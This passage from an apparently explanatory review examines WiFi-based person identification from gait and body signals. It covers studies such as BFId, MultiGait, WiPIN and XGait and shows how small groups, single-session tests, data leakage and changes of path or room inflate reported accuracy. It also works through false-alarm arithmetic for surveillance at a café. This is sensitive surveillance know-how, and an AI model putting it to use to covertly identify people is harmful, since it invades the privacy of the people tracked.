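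*WiFi-Based Indoor Intrusion Detection via Two-Level Gait Feature Fusion Model* (Cui, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of strangers matters. The researchers recorded 20 people walking a 4.8-metre path and enrolled five of them. One part of their model learns to tell the five apart. Another learns, without using names, to compress and rebuild the features of a walk, which is meant to capture patterns that training on names alone would miss. The system combines the two sets of features and estimates the probability that the walk belongs to each enrolled person. If no probability reaches 0.65, it reports an intruder.

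With one stranger in the test, the system detected all of that person's walks and named the enrolled people correctly 92.86% of the time. With four strangers, it detected about 95% of their walks. With ten, the reported figure fell to 73.5%.

Cui and colleagues attribute the earlier, smaller decline to strangers' features becoming more alike as their number grows. But the system judges each walk separately and the enrolled people stayed the same, so adding strangers should not make any one stranger harder to detect. More likely, the first few strangers happened to be easy to tell from the enrolled people, so the result for ten strangers is the better estimate, though still a rough one.

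The 73.5% is also ambiguous, because the paper gives it both as overall accuracy and as the detection rate for strangers. If it is overall accuracy and each of the 15 people contributed the same number of walks, a system that called everyone a stranger would score 67%.

Longer recordings improved accuracy a little, from 67.8% with four seconds of walking to 73.5% with eight and 76.3% with twelve. But someone crossing a hall or passing a café window may be in range for only a few seconds.

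### Searching for one person

To search for someone, an operator first needs a recording of how that person walks. The operator could collect one while the person is carrying a phone, as in the BFId scenario, or could use video. The Engineer describes XModal-ID, a system from the University of California, Santa Barbara, which converts footage of a suspect into a simulated WiFi signal and compares it with the signal from a person behind a wall, so it needs no earlier WiFi recording of the suspect.

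The operator also needs a low false acceptance rate, which high closed-set accuracy doesn't guarantee. *Transformer Network-based Gait Identification using WiFi* (Custance, Khan and Parkinson, 2025) reported 97.9% accuracy for 25 people. *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification* (Custance, Khan and Parkinson, 2026), which calls this dataset WiStride, summarised a further test of the same system on open-set verification, with an AUC of 96.2% and an EER of 10.8%. The summary does not make clear whether these two figures come from WiStride or from one of the two public datasets that the group also used.

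The two results can both be right. To name Ana correctly among 25 people, the system only needs her stored walks to be the closest match. Verifying her is harder because the system needs a threshold that her new walks meet even on days when they match her stored walks poorly, and that other people's walks do not meet.

Suppose the café uses a system with an EER of 10.8%, set at the threshold where the EER applies, and one of the 1,000 daily passers-by is wanted. The expected numbers are

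false alarms: 999 × 0.108 ≈ 108

correct alarms: 1 × 0.892 ≈ 0.9

Only about one alarm in 120 would be for the wanted person. The system would be 89.2% accurate overall, compared with 99.9% for a system that never raised an alarm.

A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms, but the system would also miss the wanted person more often. How much more often depends on the full distribution of scores, which the EER alone does not give. One can estimate it by assuming that the scores for matching and non-matching walks follow two bell curves of equal width. With an EER of 10.8%, this implies an AUC of 96.0%, close to the reported 96.2%, so the assumption is reasonable. Only the first row of this table uses the reported error rate directly, and the others become less certain further down:

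| False acceptance rate | False alarms per 1,000 passers-by | Chance of noticing the wanted person |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | 108 | 89% |
| 1% | 10 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 27% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 11% |

Cutting false alarms to about one a day would mean missing the wanted person on nearly three days out of four.

Adding names to the list makes matters worse, because each passer-by gets compared with every wanted person. With ten wanted people and the 10.8% threshold, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of them is

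1 − (1 − 0.108)¹⁰ ≈ 68%

if the errors are independent. The café would then raise an alarm for about two-thirds of the people walking past. The true figure would probably be lower, because some of the wanted people may walk alike and attract the same false matches. To bring a stranger's overall chance back to 10.8%, the operator would need a false acceptance rate of about 1.1% per comparison, and by the same estimate the system would then miss a wanted person about 42% of the time.

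By the same arithmetic, a burglar in the flat would pass as one of its three residents about 29% of the time. That makes it a poor burglar alarm, though it would still catch most intruders. Because strangers are rare there, the main nuisance would come from residents the system failed to recognise.

At the café, the alarms could still be useful to someone who can check them another way, such as with a camera covering the pavement. The system would narrow the search from 1,000 people to about 109, with an 89% chance that the wanted person is among them. Requiring a match on two separate days would cut the false alarms to about 12 and leave an 80% chance of finding the wanted person, provided that everyone passed on both days, the observer could tell which walks belonged to the same person, and the errors on the two days were independent. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because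 a stranger who walks like the wanted person on Monday is likely to do so on Tuesday.

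## The BFId study: 161 people recognised from beamforming reports

When the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) announced the BFId study in October 2025, it also used a café as its example. KIT warned in the press release, *The Spy Who Came in from the WiFi* (2025), that a café's WiFi network could be used to identify people who walk past, and gave the accuracy as almost 100%. That figure comes from a closed-set test of 161 enrolled people in one laboratory.

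The study was the first to recognise people from BFI, and it was unusually large. Of the 24 earlier CSI systems that Todt and colleagues surveyed, only one had tried to tell more than 50 people apart.

### One laboratory, four receivers

Todt and colleagues recruited 197 people through a student panel in November 2024. Their average age was 23, and each received €15 for a visit of up to an hour. The researchers asked them not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heeled shoes, because these might have hidden how they walked.

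Each participant walked up and down the same path 20 times normally and 10 times in each of four other ways: with a backpack, carrying a crate of bottles, walking fast and going through a turnstile. Each length of the path counts as one walk, so each person did 40 normal walks and 20 of each other kind.

Two access points ran separate networks at 6 GHz, one for BFI and one for CSI, so that the researchers could record both at once. Each network had receivers in the same four positions:

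| Position | Receiver | Walking path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At hip height | Runs parallel to the line between access point and receiver |
| 2 | Directly above position 3, at 2.1 m | Crosses the line |
| 3 | At hip height | Crosses the line at right angles |
| 4 | In the next room | Does not cross the line |

For BFI, the receivers were ordinary devices on the network, and one computer outside the network picked up the reports from all four. Technical faults spoiled some recordings, which left usable BFI for 161 people and CSI for 170.

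A normal walk produced 40 feedback reports on average. Each report held 740 angles, ten for each of 74 subcarriers, so a walk yielded 29,600 numbers. In CSI, a walk yielded about 1,240 readings of 212 numbers each (the amplitude and phase of 53 subcarriers at two antennas), about 263,000 numbers in total. The researchers fed both kinds of data, rescaled but otherwise raw, to the same type of network, a plain LSTM with a softmax layer. They trained it on a random 80% of the walks, tested it on the rest and repeated this five times with new splits. Each person contributed about 32 walks to training and eight to the test.

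### Why the compressed signal did better

For normal walking, the BFI model identified the right person in 99.5% of test walks (about six errors in 1,260), and the CSI model did so in 82.4% (about 240 errors in 1,360). Random guessing would be right about 0.6% of the time. In their comparison with earlier systems, the researchers give 84.3% for CSI, a small discrepancy that does not affect the argument.

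Todt and colleagues had expected CSI to perform better than beamforming feedback, because feedback cannot contain anything that the device's own CSI lacks and CSI readings arrived about 28 times as often.

One of their explanations is that the compression removes noise. The mathematics supports this for at least one kind of noise, the random phase θ that a receiver adds to each packet. With that phase included, the factorisation from which the device takes its feedback becomes

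e^(jθ) · H = (e^(jθ) · U) Σ V†

The random phase ends up in U, which the device discards, so it does not change V. A change in the receiver's amplification goes into Σ and does not change V either. The CSI model had no such protection. Half of its 212 numbers per reading were phases, which the researchers left uncleaned to imitate an attacker with no knowledge of radio. Wang and colleagues write in *Path to Diversity* that feedback is more stable than CSI but contains less detail.

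The other explanation is that each report covers more of the space. It summarises the channel between four antennas on the access point and two on the device, or eight pairs, while the CSI readings covered only two pairs. The CSI readings may also have covered a narrower band. The researchers used those with 53 subcarriers, which are typical of packets sent in an old 20 MHz format, an eighth of the width of the 160 MHz channel. They set aside the 16% with 2,025 subcarriers because the shorter readings were far more frequent.

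The network may also have put CSI at a disadvantage. Accuracy on CSI rose slightly when the researchers removed about half of the readings, and they suspect that an LSTM loses information from the start of such a long recording.

Later results suggest that the accuracy gap between BFI and CSI has more to do with the simple model than with the signals. In *MultiGait*, Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026) recorded 199 people with WiFi, cameras, radar and lidar, and tested the BFId network alongside LW-WiID, an older system that cleans CSI before training on it. With training and test walks from the same visit, the BFId network scored between 97.2% and 99.3% on BFI, depending on the receiver, and between 83.8% and 87.9% on CSI. LW-WiID scored between 97.9% and 99.6% on CSI. BFI's main advantage for an attacker is therefore that it is easy to collect and needs little preparation.

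### Other ways of walking

The researchers then tested the models trained on normal walks on the other four kinds of walk, without further training. The CSI model recognised 50 to 60% of the walks with a backpack or a crate, but only about 10% of the fast walks and those through the turnstile. Todt and colleagues report that the BFI model remained reliable for all four, though it was weaker on fast walking and the turnstile. They show its results in a chart but give no figures in the text.

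The researchers' explanation is that carrying a backpack or a crate barely changes how the legs move, while hurrying or passing through a turnstile does. This fits the order of the CSI results, but the backpack and the crate still lowered the CSI model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, so the model must have relied on more than leg movement.

The BFI result is harder to explain by gait. People in a hurry take quicker steps and cross the room faster, so a model that relied on rhythm or speed should have done much worse. The BFI model probably relied more on something that stays the same at any pace. But each person did all five kinds of walking during one visit, so their body, clothes and shoes were the same, and the room presumably changed little.

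### A separate model for each receiver position

When the researchers trained and tested a BFI model at the same position, it did well at all four positions, though slightly less well at position 4, in the next room. They had expected position 1 to be weaker too, because nobody crosses its line to the access point, but it gave the highest accuracy. They suggest that a walker disturbs this link only slightly but along the whole path, whereas at position 3 the disturbance is larger but brief. The CSI models did about equally well at the three positions at hip height and worse at the raised one.

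The models did not work at positions they had not been trained on. After training at position 1, both the BFI and the CSI model were less than 5% accurate at each of the other three positions, though this is better than guessing. The best result, just over 25%, came from training on BFI at position 3 and testing at position 2, which differ only in height. CSI stayed below 5% even for this pair.

Todt and colleagues had predicted this failure. A device in a different position receives different reflections, so the same step changes different angles by different amounts, and the model has not learned to match the patterns from the two positions.

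An observer who collects every device's reports could still cover several positions, since a single walk provides training data for all of them. But the observer would have to train on each position, and the devices would have to stay in place. A television on the café wall might be usable for months, but a model trained on a customer's laptop would probably fail once the customer changed tables.

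Press coverage did not mention that recognition failed across recording angles. KIT said in its release that the accuracy held "independently of the perspective or their gait", and Dumé (2025), in *Is your WiFi spying on you?*, reported nearly 100% accuracy regardless of the recording angle. These descriptions are correct if they mean that a model can be trained for any of the four angles, but most readers would probably take them to mean that a person recorded from one angle can be recognised from another.

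Both reports also mention the 197 participants but not that the BFI result covers 161 of them. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers identify people through ordinary Wi-Fi routers with 99.5% accuracy* attributes the result to a subset of 170 participants, the number for CSI. The description of an audio programme that KIT (2025) published in November rounds the accuracy up to 100%.

### Gait, body or clothes

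Todt and colleagues attribute the recognition to biometric information, and they designed the study around gait. But they acknowledge that they do not know how a person's walk affects the individual angles in a beamforming report.

The BFId results suggest that the BFI model makes limited use of gait in the usual sense. The four receivers recorded every walk at the same time, so the walker's speed, step rate and time on the path were identical in all four recordings. A model that depended mainly on these should have kept much of its accuracy at another receiver position, but this one kept almost none. This is not conclusive, because a network can fail on unfamiliar data even when some of what it learned still applies. But ten reports a second are also too few to follow a swinging leg. The model more likely learned how each person's body altered one particular radio link at each point along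 one particular path.

WiFi signals can identify people by their bodies alone. In *WiPIN*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2018) had 30 people stand still midway between two small computers 2.4 metres apart. They made 30 five-second CSI recordings of each person, using 20 for training and ten for testing. To focus on the body, they kept the part of the signal that arrived first and suppressed the later echoes from the room. A support vector machine then identified the right person 92% of the time, although the only movement was breathing and swaying.

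The researchers think the signal depends on how a body reflects and absorbs radio waves, which varies with its shape, fat and muscle. In a preliminary test on ten people, they measured body fat and muscle with a household scale and found they could predict both from the CSI. Ten people are too few to show how precise such predictions would be in general.

WiPIN also tested ten people on 15 consecutive days, and the model trained on the first day's recordings was still about 90% accurate after ten days. The model must therefore have learned more than the state of the equipment on the first day. However, the task was easy, since guessing among ten people is right 10% of the time and everyone stood on the same spot.

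Feedback reports also contain information about the body, which Zhang and colleagues used to estimate the positions of people's joints with an average error of 8.64 cm. They needed two links at right angles and rearranged antennas, and they removed the reflections from walls and furniture before training. Todt and colleagues did none of this, so their network received angles that described the whole channel, including the room.

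It is less clear whether the BFId network uses body size. In MultiGait, Todt and colleagues retrained it to infer personal attributes. From BFI, it identified a person's gender correctly 44% to 60% of the time, depending on the receiver, compared with about 50% for guessing. Men and women differ in average height and build, so a network that had learned to measure bodies should have done better. A lidar system was right more than 95% of the time. The researchers had tuned the BFI network for identification and did not adjust it for this task, so a model built for the task might do better.

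Clothes may matter too, because they change how a body reflects and absorbs the signal. Wang and colleagues tested this in WiPIN by recording ten people in summer, autumn and winter clothes. The model averaged 94% accuracy when it was trained and tested on the same kind of clothes. When it was trained on one kind and tested on all three, accuracy fell to 77% in the worst case. That test included the clothes it had trained on, so if it was 94% accurate on those, it was about 68% accurate on the other two kinds.

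Each person in BFId wore one outfit for the whole visit, so the network could have identified people by their clothes as easily as by their bodies. Todt and colleagues note that their dress rules could have made recognition easier or harder, because close-fitting clothes expose the gait but also make people look more alike.

### The empty-room test

The last possibility is that the network recognised each person's recording session. A room and its equipment can change over two weeks of recording as someone moves a chair, nudges an antenna or lets a device warm up. If the channel differed slightly during each person's visit, a network could learn those differences instead of the people. The random split would not reveal this, because most test walks came directly before or after a training walk by the same person.

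Todt and colleagues were surprised by how accurate BFI was, so they checked whether the model had learned the state of the room. They had recorded the empty room for 45 seconds before participants arrived, and they gave these recordings to the trained closed-set model, which could only predict one of the participants. If it had learned the room's state, it should have predicted the person who walked just before or just after the recording. The researchers therefore looked at its two most likely predictions, and the top-2 accuracy was 2.34%.

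How this compares with chance depends on what counts as correct. If only one person is the right answer, two guesses among 161 names succeed 1.24% of the time. If the person before and the person after both count, as the reasoning behind the test suggests, the chance level is

1 − (159/161 × 158/160) ≈ 2.5%

By that count, the model did no better than guessing. Even by the other, it was wrong more than 97% of the time.

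The empty-room test makes it unlikely that the room alone produced a signal pattern the model could use. It does not show whether the model relied on people's clothes or shoes, because those were absent from the empty room.

It also does not fully rule out that the network used the room to identify people. The network was trained only on recordings of people walking, so its output for anything else is more or less arbitrary. A network trained to identify people from portraits, each taken against a different wall, may rely partly on the wall and still give a random name for a photograph of the bare wall, because every photograph it was trained on included a face. In the same way, the BFId network could have learned how a walking body looks against the state of the room at a particular hour. A stricter check would be to train a second network on the empty-room recordings and see whether it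 could tell the visits apart.

### When people came back

Recording the same person on another day would separate the person from the session more directly. BFId has no such recordings because each participant came only once. MultiGait's overview of datasets also lists BFId as a single-session study.

All 199 MultiGait participants came in November 2024, and 64 of them returned in February 2025, March 2025 or both. The researchers trained the BFId network on the November and March recordings and tested it on those from February. The network identified people correctly from BFI 0.7 to 1.2% of the time, depending on the receiver, compared with 97.2 to 99.3% within a single visit. Accuracy on CSI was 0.2 to 1.9%. Both results are close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among 199 people.

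On the same visits, the best lidar system identified the walker in 74% to 78% of walks, and the best depth-camera system did so in 65% to 77%. Both systems use the outline of the body and how it moves, so the participants' shape and gait had stayed consistent enough for other sensors to recognise them in most walks.

Todt and colleagues suspect that the softmax layer causes the drop in accuracy between visits. A network trained to label recordings with names can use anything that correlates with the name, including the circumstances of the visit, whereas most of the camera systems learn by comparing recordings with one another. The WiFi results are a weak test of this idea. FreeSense, which compares waveforms directly and has no softmax layer, also fell to between 0.6% and 1.8% across visits, but its accuracy within one visit was only 19 to 35%.

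Another explanation is that the room had changed. Raw feedback angles depend on every reflection, including those from furniture and walls, so a modest change in the laboratory between November and February could have shifted the input for everyone. The network might then have learned real features of each person's body but been able to recognise them only in the room as it had been. The available results are not enough to tell whether this happened or the network had partly learned to recognise the visits. In either case, the 99.5% result in BFId shows how well the model recognises someone within the same hour. It does not show whether a café could recognise that person the following week.

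MultiGait is also the closest thing to a replication of BFId, but it is not independent. It comes from the same institute, and the participants probably overlap. Both studies recruited from a student panel in November 2024, with 197 and 199 people whose average ages were 23.2 and 23.4, and both used the same model of access point and the same five ways of walking. The researchers do not say whether the participants were the same people. If they were, the high scores within a single visit come largely from recordings the team had already analysed.

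Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2026) released 64.1 GB of encrypted recordings in *Dataset to BFId*, and KIT's *BFId Dataset* page offers access for non-commercial research to anyone who signs an agreement. Of the 197 participants, 181 agreed to share their recordings. As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a reanalysis. Researchers could use the existing recordings to investigate some of the open questions, for example by subtracting the empty-room channel from each walk before training, or by testing only on the last walks of each visit.

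## Why small groups of known walkers give high scores

The BFId recordings also help explain why earlier systems did so well. In the survey by Todt and colleagues, every CSI system that exceeded 90% accuracy was choosing among 50 people or fewer. Small groups are an obvious explanation for the high scores, but other features of laboratory tests can also raise them. Each person usually supplies dozens of similar walks along one path in a single visit. Some researchers also cut their recordings into overlapping pieces, which can put almost the same data into both the training and test sets.

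### Few candidates

Every extra candidate is another opportunity for a mistake. Suppose that a new walk by Ana is closer to her own stored walks than to those of any one rival with probability q, and that the rivals are independent of each other. With N candidates, the system names her correctly with probability

q^(N−1)

With FreeSense, Xin and colleagues reached 94.5% accuracy for two people. Setting q to 0.945 predicts 75% for six people and 64% for nine, but the measured figures were 88.9% and 75.5%. Accuracy probably fell more slowly than predicted because the errors were concentrated among a few people with similar builds or ways of walking. It fell even more slowly in WiPIN, where people stood still. Wang and colleagues drew random groups of different sizes from their 30 volunteers, and accuracy went from 100% for two people to 92% for all 30.

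Todt and colleagues trained three older systems on the BFId recordings of CSI to test the effect of group size. They used normal walks at position 1, where the path runs parallel to the line between access point and receiver. They drew five random groups at each of six sizes, from 6 to 120 people, and also used the full set of 170.

| System | Group size in the original study | Accuracy in the original study | Accuracy on BFId groups of that size | Larger groups |
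|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSense | 6 | 88.9% | 69.1% | Much lower |
| CAUTION | 15 | 88.9% | 80.3% | Similar to the BFId network on the full set |
| LW-WiID | 50 | 99.7% | 100.0% | Still very high on the full set, and better than the BFId network |

Only LW-WiID attained its claimed accuracy, although Todt and colleagues write that all three systems did. FreeSense fell 20 points short. Its results for the five groups of six people varied by about 8 points, so an unlucky choice of people probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

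The receiver's position may explain some of the drop. FreeSense relies on people crossing the line between the two devices, which nobody does at position 1. The re-run is therefore weak evidence about how FreeSense would do with six people in its own entrance hall. The further drop in larger groups is more convincing, because FreeSense also did badly among the 199 people in MultiGait.

CAUTION did worse than the BFId network on medium-sized groups but matched it on the full set, and its accuracy varied a lot between groups of the same size. Todt and colleagues conclude that CAUTION needs more training data. Adding people to such a test gives the model more people to confuse with one another but also more training walks, so accuracy does not have to fall as the group grows.

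LW-WiID is the strongest evidence that group size alone does not explain high scores. Another team reproduced its result for 50 people with different equipment, and LW-WiID still did very well with more than three times as many people. The BFI result also supports this conclusion. The network identified the right person in 99.5% of walks with 161 candidates, so on average it can have ranked any given wrong candidate above the right person in at most 0.5% of walks. FreeSense made that mistake in 5.5% of walks when there was only one wrong candidate.

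### Many similar walks

When Todt and colleagues cut the BFId training data from about 32 walks per person to eight, accuracy stayed above 90% with BFI but fell to 28% with CSI. That is still nearly 50 times better than guessing among 170 people, but it is a third of the same network's accuracy with 32 walks.

Todt and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the recordings. A walk produces about nine times as many numbers in CSI as in BFI, so with only eight examples per person, a network could learn many more chance patterns from CSI as if they identified the walker. FreeSense also did better with more training walks per person.

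The eight walks were probably more useful than eight walks from ordinary life would be. A café could record eight walks in four days from someone who passes twice a day, but the person's clothes, speed and route would vary more than they do within an hour in a laboratory. The BFI figure is therefore a lower limit on how many walks the café would need.

Training on fewer walks also leaves fewer test walks directly before or after a training walk. The share falls from about 96% with 32 training walks per person to about 36% with eight. The BFI network still got more than 90% of test walks right, so it did not depend on having a training walk directly before or after each test walk. But every test walk came from the same visit as the training walks.

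### One path

If everyone follows the same line across the room, position affects all the recordings in roughly the same way, so the remaining differences are easier to link to a person. Xin and colleagues used only line crossings because they considered it difficult to recognise people from the signal produced by arbitrary walking. Even adding walks in the return direction lowered the accuracy of their system, FreeSense.

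The XGait recordings are less restrictive. Xu and colleagues fixed the start and end points but let people choose how much to curve their path, and the paths include turns and crossings. They also had people warm up so that hesitant steps would not affect the recordings. The warm-up makes the walks more natural, but also more alike than everyday walks, such as coming through a door carrying shopping.

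A network can also identify people by the path they walk, rather than by their gait. Suppose that Ana and Ben both walk parallel to a four-metre link, Ana 1 m away from it and Ben 1.2 m away. At the midpoint, the route of the echo is 4.47 m long for Ana and 4.66 m for Ben. The difference is about 3.4 wavelengths at 5.31 GHz, so the two echoes arrive at different points in the cycle. If Ana and Ben each kept the same distance from the link throughout the visit, a network could tell them apart by that habit, but the habit might not last until the following week.

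Small groups do not always give high scores when the walking paths vary. In the survey by Todt and colleagues, GaitSense reached only 76% for 11 people, who crossed the link at four different angles and also walked in a square and a circle. LW-WiID reached 99.7% for 50 people, who all crossed at right angles. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the paths may not explain the whole gap, but group size doesn't explain it.

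### Overlapping pieces of one recording

Many sensing systems do not process a recording whole. They cut it into windows of equal length, and often start each window shortly after the previous one to get more training examples. If each window has length L and starts a step s after the one before, neighbouring windows share a fraction

(L − s) / L

of their data. Two-second windows taken every 0.1 seconds therefore share 95% with the next one. A four-second walk gives 21 of them.

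If a researcher then assigns 80% of the windows to training at random, about 17 of the 21 go into training and four into the test. There is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of a test window's two neighbours is in the training set. The model can get nearly all the test windows right by matching each one to a near-copy labelled with the same person, even if it has learned nothing that would help with a new walk. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training.

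Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured the effect with a different kind of sensor. They carried phones through two disused mines and trained LSTM networks to use small distortions of the Earth's magnetic field to identify which stretch of tunnel a phone was in. Their longest windows covered 14 seconds, or 700 readings, so windows that started one reading apart shared 99.86% of their data.

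Increasing the step from 2 readings to 20 lowered the networks' precision under a random split by a median of 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, and increasing it from 2 to 100 lowered it by 0.256. Precision is the share of the model's answers for a location that are correct, averaged over all locations. Part of the drop occurs because a larger step also leaves fewer windows to train on.

Platte and colleagues trained 112 versions of their model, each on three different splits of the data. Median precision was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 on a phone that had contributed no training data, and 0.532 on a new person carrying a new phone. Random-split scores were also a poor guide to choosing a version. Among the 83 versions that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those with higher scores tended to do worse on new phones and new people. Platte and colleagues treat a random-split result only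 as an upper limit, and say that researchers should always report with it how much the training and test data overlap.

Overlap between training and test data cannot explain the main results on recognising walkers described so far. BFId, FreeSense and the XGait benchmark treat each walk as one example, so no part of a walk can be in both sets. Avola and colleagues, who studied people standing still, used one-second windows that overlapped by half, but they split the recordings into training and test data before cutting the windows, so overlapping windows stayed in the same set. Splitting the recordings first doesn't remove similarities that come from recording everyone in the same room under the same conditions.

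### Similar data without overlap

WiFi activity recognition, in which a model works out what someone is doing, shows how much these similarities can matter. In *FuseFi*, Dong, Yang and Srivastava (2025) recorded eight people doing six activities, such as walking, boxing and sitting, for two minutes each. They cut the recordings into 1,440 non-overlapping four-second windows, 30 from each recording. With a random 80:20 split, their model identified the activity correctly 96.9% of the time.

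They then trained the model on seven people and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each person. Accuracy fell to 41.6%, while guessing among the six activities would give about 17%. Too little training data is unlikely to explain the drop, since seven people supply 1,260 windows and the random split left only 1,152 for training. The model had apparently learned more about how these particular people moved, or what the signal looked like during their recordings, than about what boxing or sitting looks like in general.

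Dong and colleagues recovered accuracy by retraining only the model's final layer on a few examples from the new person. Five labelled windows per activity, about two minutes of data in all, raised accuracy to 91.3%, and ten raised it to 94.7%.

The examples came from the same two-minute recordings as the test windows, so they would have helped the model adjust to the person's position, clothes and surroundings at that moment as well as to the person. The experiment does not show whether a system set up this way for a new user would still reach 91.3% the next day without new examples.

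*Mitigating Data Leakage in a WiFi CSI Benchmark for Human Action Recognition* (Varga, 2024) found the same problem in a public dataset of three people doing seven activities. The dataset's creators had split the recordings at random. Varga retrained their four models on a random split, then retrained them on two of the people and tested them on the third.

| Model and data | Same people in training and test | New person in the test |
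|---|---|---|
| FuseFi, its own recordings (Dong and colleagues) | 96.9% | 41.6% |
| FuseFi, a public dataset called WiFall (Dong and colleagues) | 89.6% | 43.2% |
| Convolutional network on images of the signal (Varga) | 92.2% | 66.4% |
| Convolutional network on the signal itself (Varga) | 86.9% | 55.0% |
| LSTM (Varga) | 89.3% | 61.8% |
| LSTM that reads the signal in both directions (Varga) | 93.6% | 62.2% |

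Varga's figures for a new person are rough because they come from testing one person after training on only two. Still, all four models lost at least 25 percentage points, although the training set shrank only from about 315 recordings to 280. An earlier audit, *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition*, traced another team's 99% accuracy to the same kind of split.

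### Why identity needs a second visit

A closed-set model can identify only the people it was trained on, because it has no output for anyone else. Researchers therefore have to test its identification accuracy on those same people.

Activity recognition models are tested on people left out of training so that they can't rely on who is moving, which goes along with the right answer in the laboratory but won't in use. When the task is to identify the person, the model can rely in the same way on the visit during which each person was recorded.

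If each person comes only once, as in BFId, no split of the recordings into training and test sets can separate the effect of the person from the effect of the visit. To separate them, researchers have to invite people back.

Time can affect a model as much as a change of person does. *Exposing the CSI* (2023), a study of activity recognition, trained a system on one person and found that it did about as well on another person in the same room as it did on the original person some time later. For identity, the clearest example is the BFId network, which failed when the MultiGait participants returned after some months.

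Systems that compare walks by distance should be tested on people who were absent from training, with the stored walk and the new walk recorded on different visits. If both walks come from the same hour, the system may be matching the conditions at that time rather than the person.

Braga and colleagues recommend keeping sessions separate to prevent leakage between training and test data, and found that researchers apply such precautions inconsistently. They also found no standard datasets or test procedures in the field. Varga's audits cover activity recognition, and nobody seems to have published a similar audit of a WiFi dataset for identifying people.

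An audit might check whether the same people appear in a dataset's training and test walks. *WhoFi* tested re-identification on NTU-Fi, a widely used dataset with 60 short walks by each of 14 people, who wore a T-shirt, then added a coat, then a backpack. The dataset comes divided into 546 training walks and 294 test walks. Since 546 is not a multiple of 60, at least one person's walks must be in both sets. The numbers fit a split of 39 training walks and 21 test walks per person, so the model probably trained on everyone it later had to match.

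A café system would mostly have to re-identify people who were absent from training, so a high score on this dataset would not show that it could do so. The training and test sets may also both include all three outfits, since 39 and 21 are both divisible by three. If so, the test would not show whether the system can recognise someone in a coat it has no recording of. An auditor could find out by checking the outfit and recording date of each walk, then retrain the published models on one outfit or date and test them on another.

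## When the path, the room, the day or the clothes change

A model trained on data from one outfit or date may do much worse on another. The cause is domain shift, a difference between training and use conditions that lowers accuracy. Several such differences would occur at once in a café, because customers take different routes to the counter, staff move the tables, and people wear coats in November and T-shirts in June. Each change affects the signal differently, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

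### How each change alters the signal

When Ana walks past a transmitter and a receiver, the length of her echo's route changes at the rate

r = (u_T + u_R) · v

where v is her velocity, u_T is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the transmitter towards her, and u_R is the same from the receiver. Suppose the devices are four metres apart, and Ana is two metres to one side of the midpoint, walking at 1.3 m/s. If she walks straight away from the line between the devices, r is 1.84 m/s, which gives the 33 Hz torso shift of the earlier example. If she walks at 45 degrees to that line, the shift is 23 Hz, and if she walks parallel to it, the shift at that moment is zero.

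Her position matters as well as her direction. When she is half a metre from the line and walking straight away from it at the same speed, the shift is only 11 Hz. The shifts from her legs shrink in the same proportion, so a model trained on one path receives a squashed version of her spectrogram on another. *Gate-ID* describes a system for recognising people in smart homes that also had to deal with mirror-like patterns, which the paper attributes to the direction of walking and the orientation of the antennas.

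A new room changes the fixed part of the channel. If the furniture there halves that part, an echo that used to make the signal vary by 10% either way makes it vary by 20%. Filtering the recording removes only part of the room's effect, because some waves bounce off Ana and then off a wall, and the Doppler shifts of these echoes depend on where the wall is.

For *CrossSense*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2018) recorded people walking past a pair of devices in a hall, a corridor and a furnished room. For one person, two recordings differed by 40% more on average when they came from different rooms than when they came from the same room. On a chart, 60 of that person's walks formed three clusters, one for each room.

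The signal can also drift from day to day in a room that looks the same. Moving a chair one centimetre away from both devices lengthens its echo's path by up to two centimetres, about a third of a wavelength at 5.31 GHz. The access point may also switch to another channel, which changes the wavelength and so how the echoes add up.

Clothes change the strength of the echo, depending on the fabric, and heavy shoes can change the gait itself.

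### An unfamiliar path

The XGait recordings allow some of these changes to be studied separately. Xu and colleagues recruited 27 people aged 20 to 35 from their own laboratory, 23 of them men, and recorded more than 22,000 walks:

| Setting | People | WiFi recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, nine paths | 20 | 10,816 |
| Home, five paths | 19 | 4,753 |
| Meeting room, five paths | 20 | 5,005 |
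| Meeting room, several days within one week | 6 | 1,710 |

They recorded sound at the same time. A loudspeaker played a steady 19 kHz tone, near the upper limit of human hearing, and three microphones picked up the echoes. The tone's wavelength is about 1.8 cm, a third of the WiFi wavelength, so the same movement produces about three times the Doppler shift. The sound recordings serve as a control because they capture the same steps. If a person can be identified from the sound but not from the WiFi, their gait cannot have changed beyond recognition.

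With a random split, both WiFi and sound came close to perfect accuracy at home. Xu and colleagues then trained the models on three of the home's five paths, used the fourth to choose settings and tested on the fifth. For their plain convolutional network, the results were:

| Input | Accuracy on the unseen path | People identified in more than half of their walks |
|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 38.9% | 7 of 19 |
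| Sound | 64.0% | 14 of 19 |
| Both | 68.75% | 17 of 19 |

Guessing among 19 people would be right about 5% of the time, so WiFi still carried some information about identity. With WiFi, the network had learned patterns tied to where people walked. A smaller training set doesn't explain the drop, because training on three of the five paths uses 60% of the walks, the same share as in the random split. The room was also the same.

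With either input alone, the network tended to misidentify several people as the same two volunteers. It confused some people even when their heights and weights were quite different.

The laboratory test was easier in one respect, because the training set included a curved path from the same group that joined the same two markers as the straight test path. WiFi accuracy still fell sharply. In the meeting room, WiFi and sound both lost more accuracy than they had at home, and sound lost slightly more than WiFi. Xu and colleagues blame the large table in the middle, which was about as high as the devices and blocked the direct signal.

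Each of these tests held out only one path, so the figures are rough. Accuracy on the unseen path also varied widely in a further laboratory experiment with two WiFi receivers, from 43.75% with one microphone to 67.19% with two and 49.57% with three. Xu and colleagues suggest that some extra links supply unreliable data, but the 18-point drop after adding the third microphone may also reflect chance differences between training runs. The 38.9% at home could probably change by many points with a different test path, but the gap between it and the random-split result is much too large to explain this way.

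### Another day and other clothes

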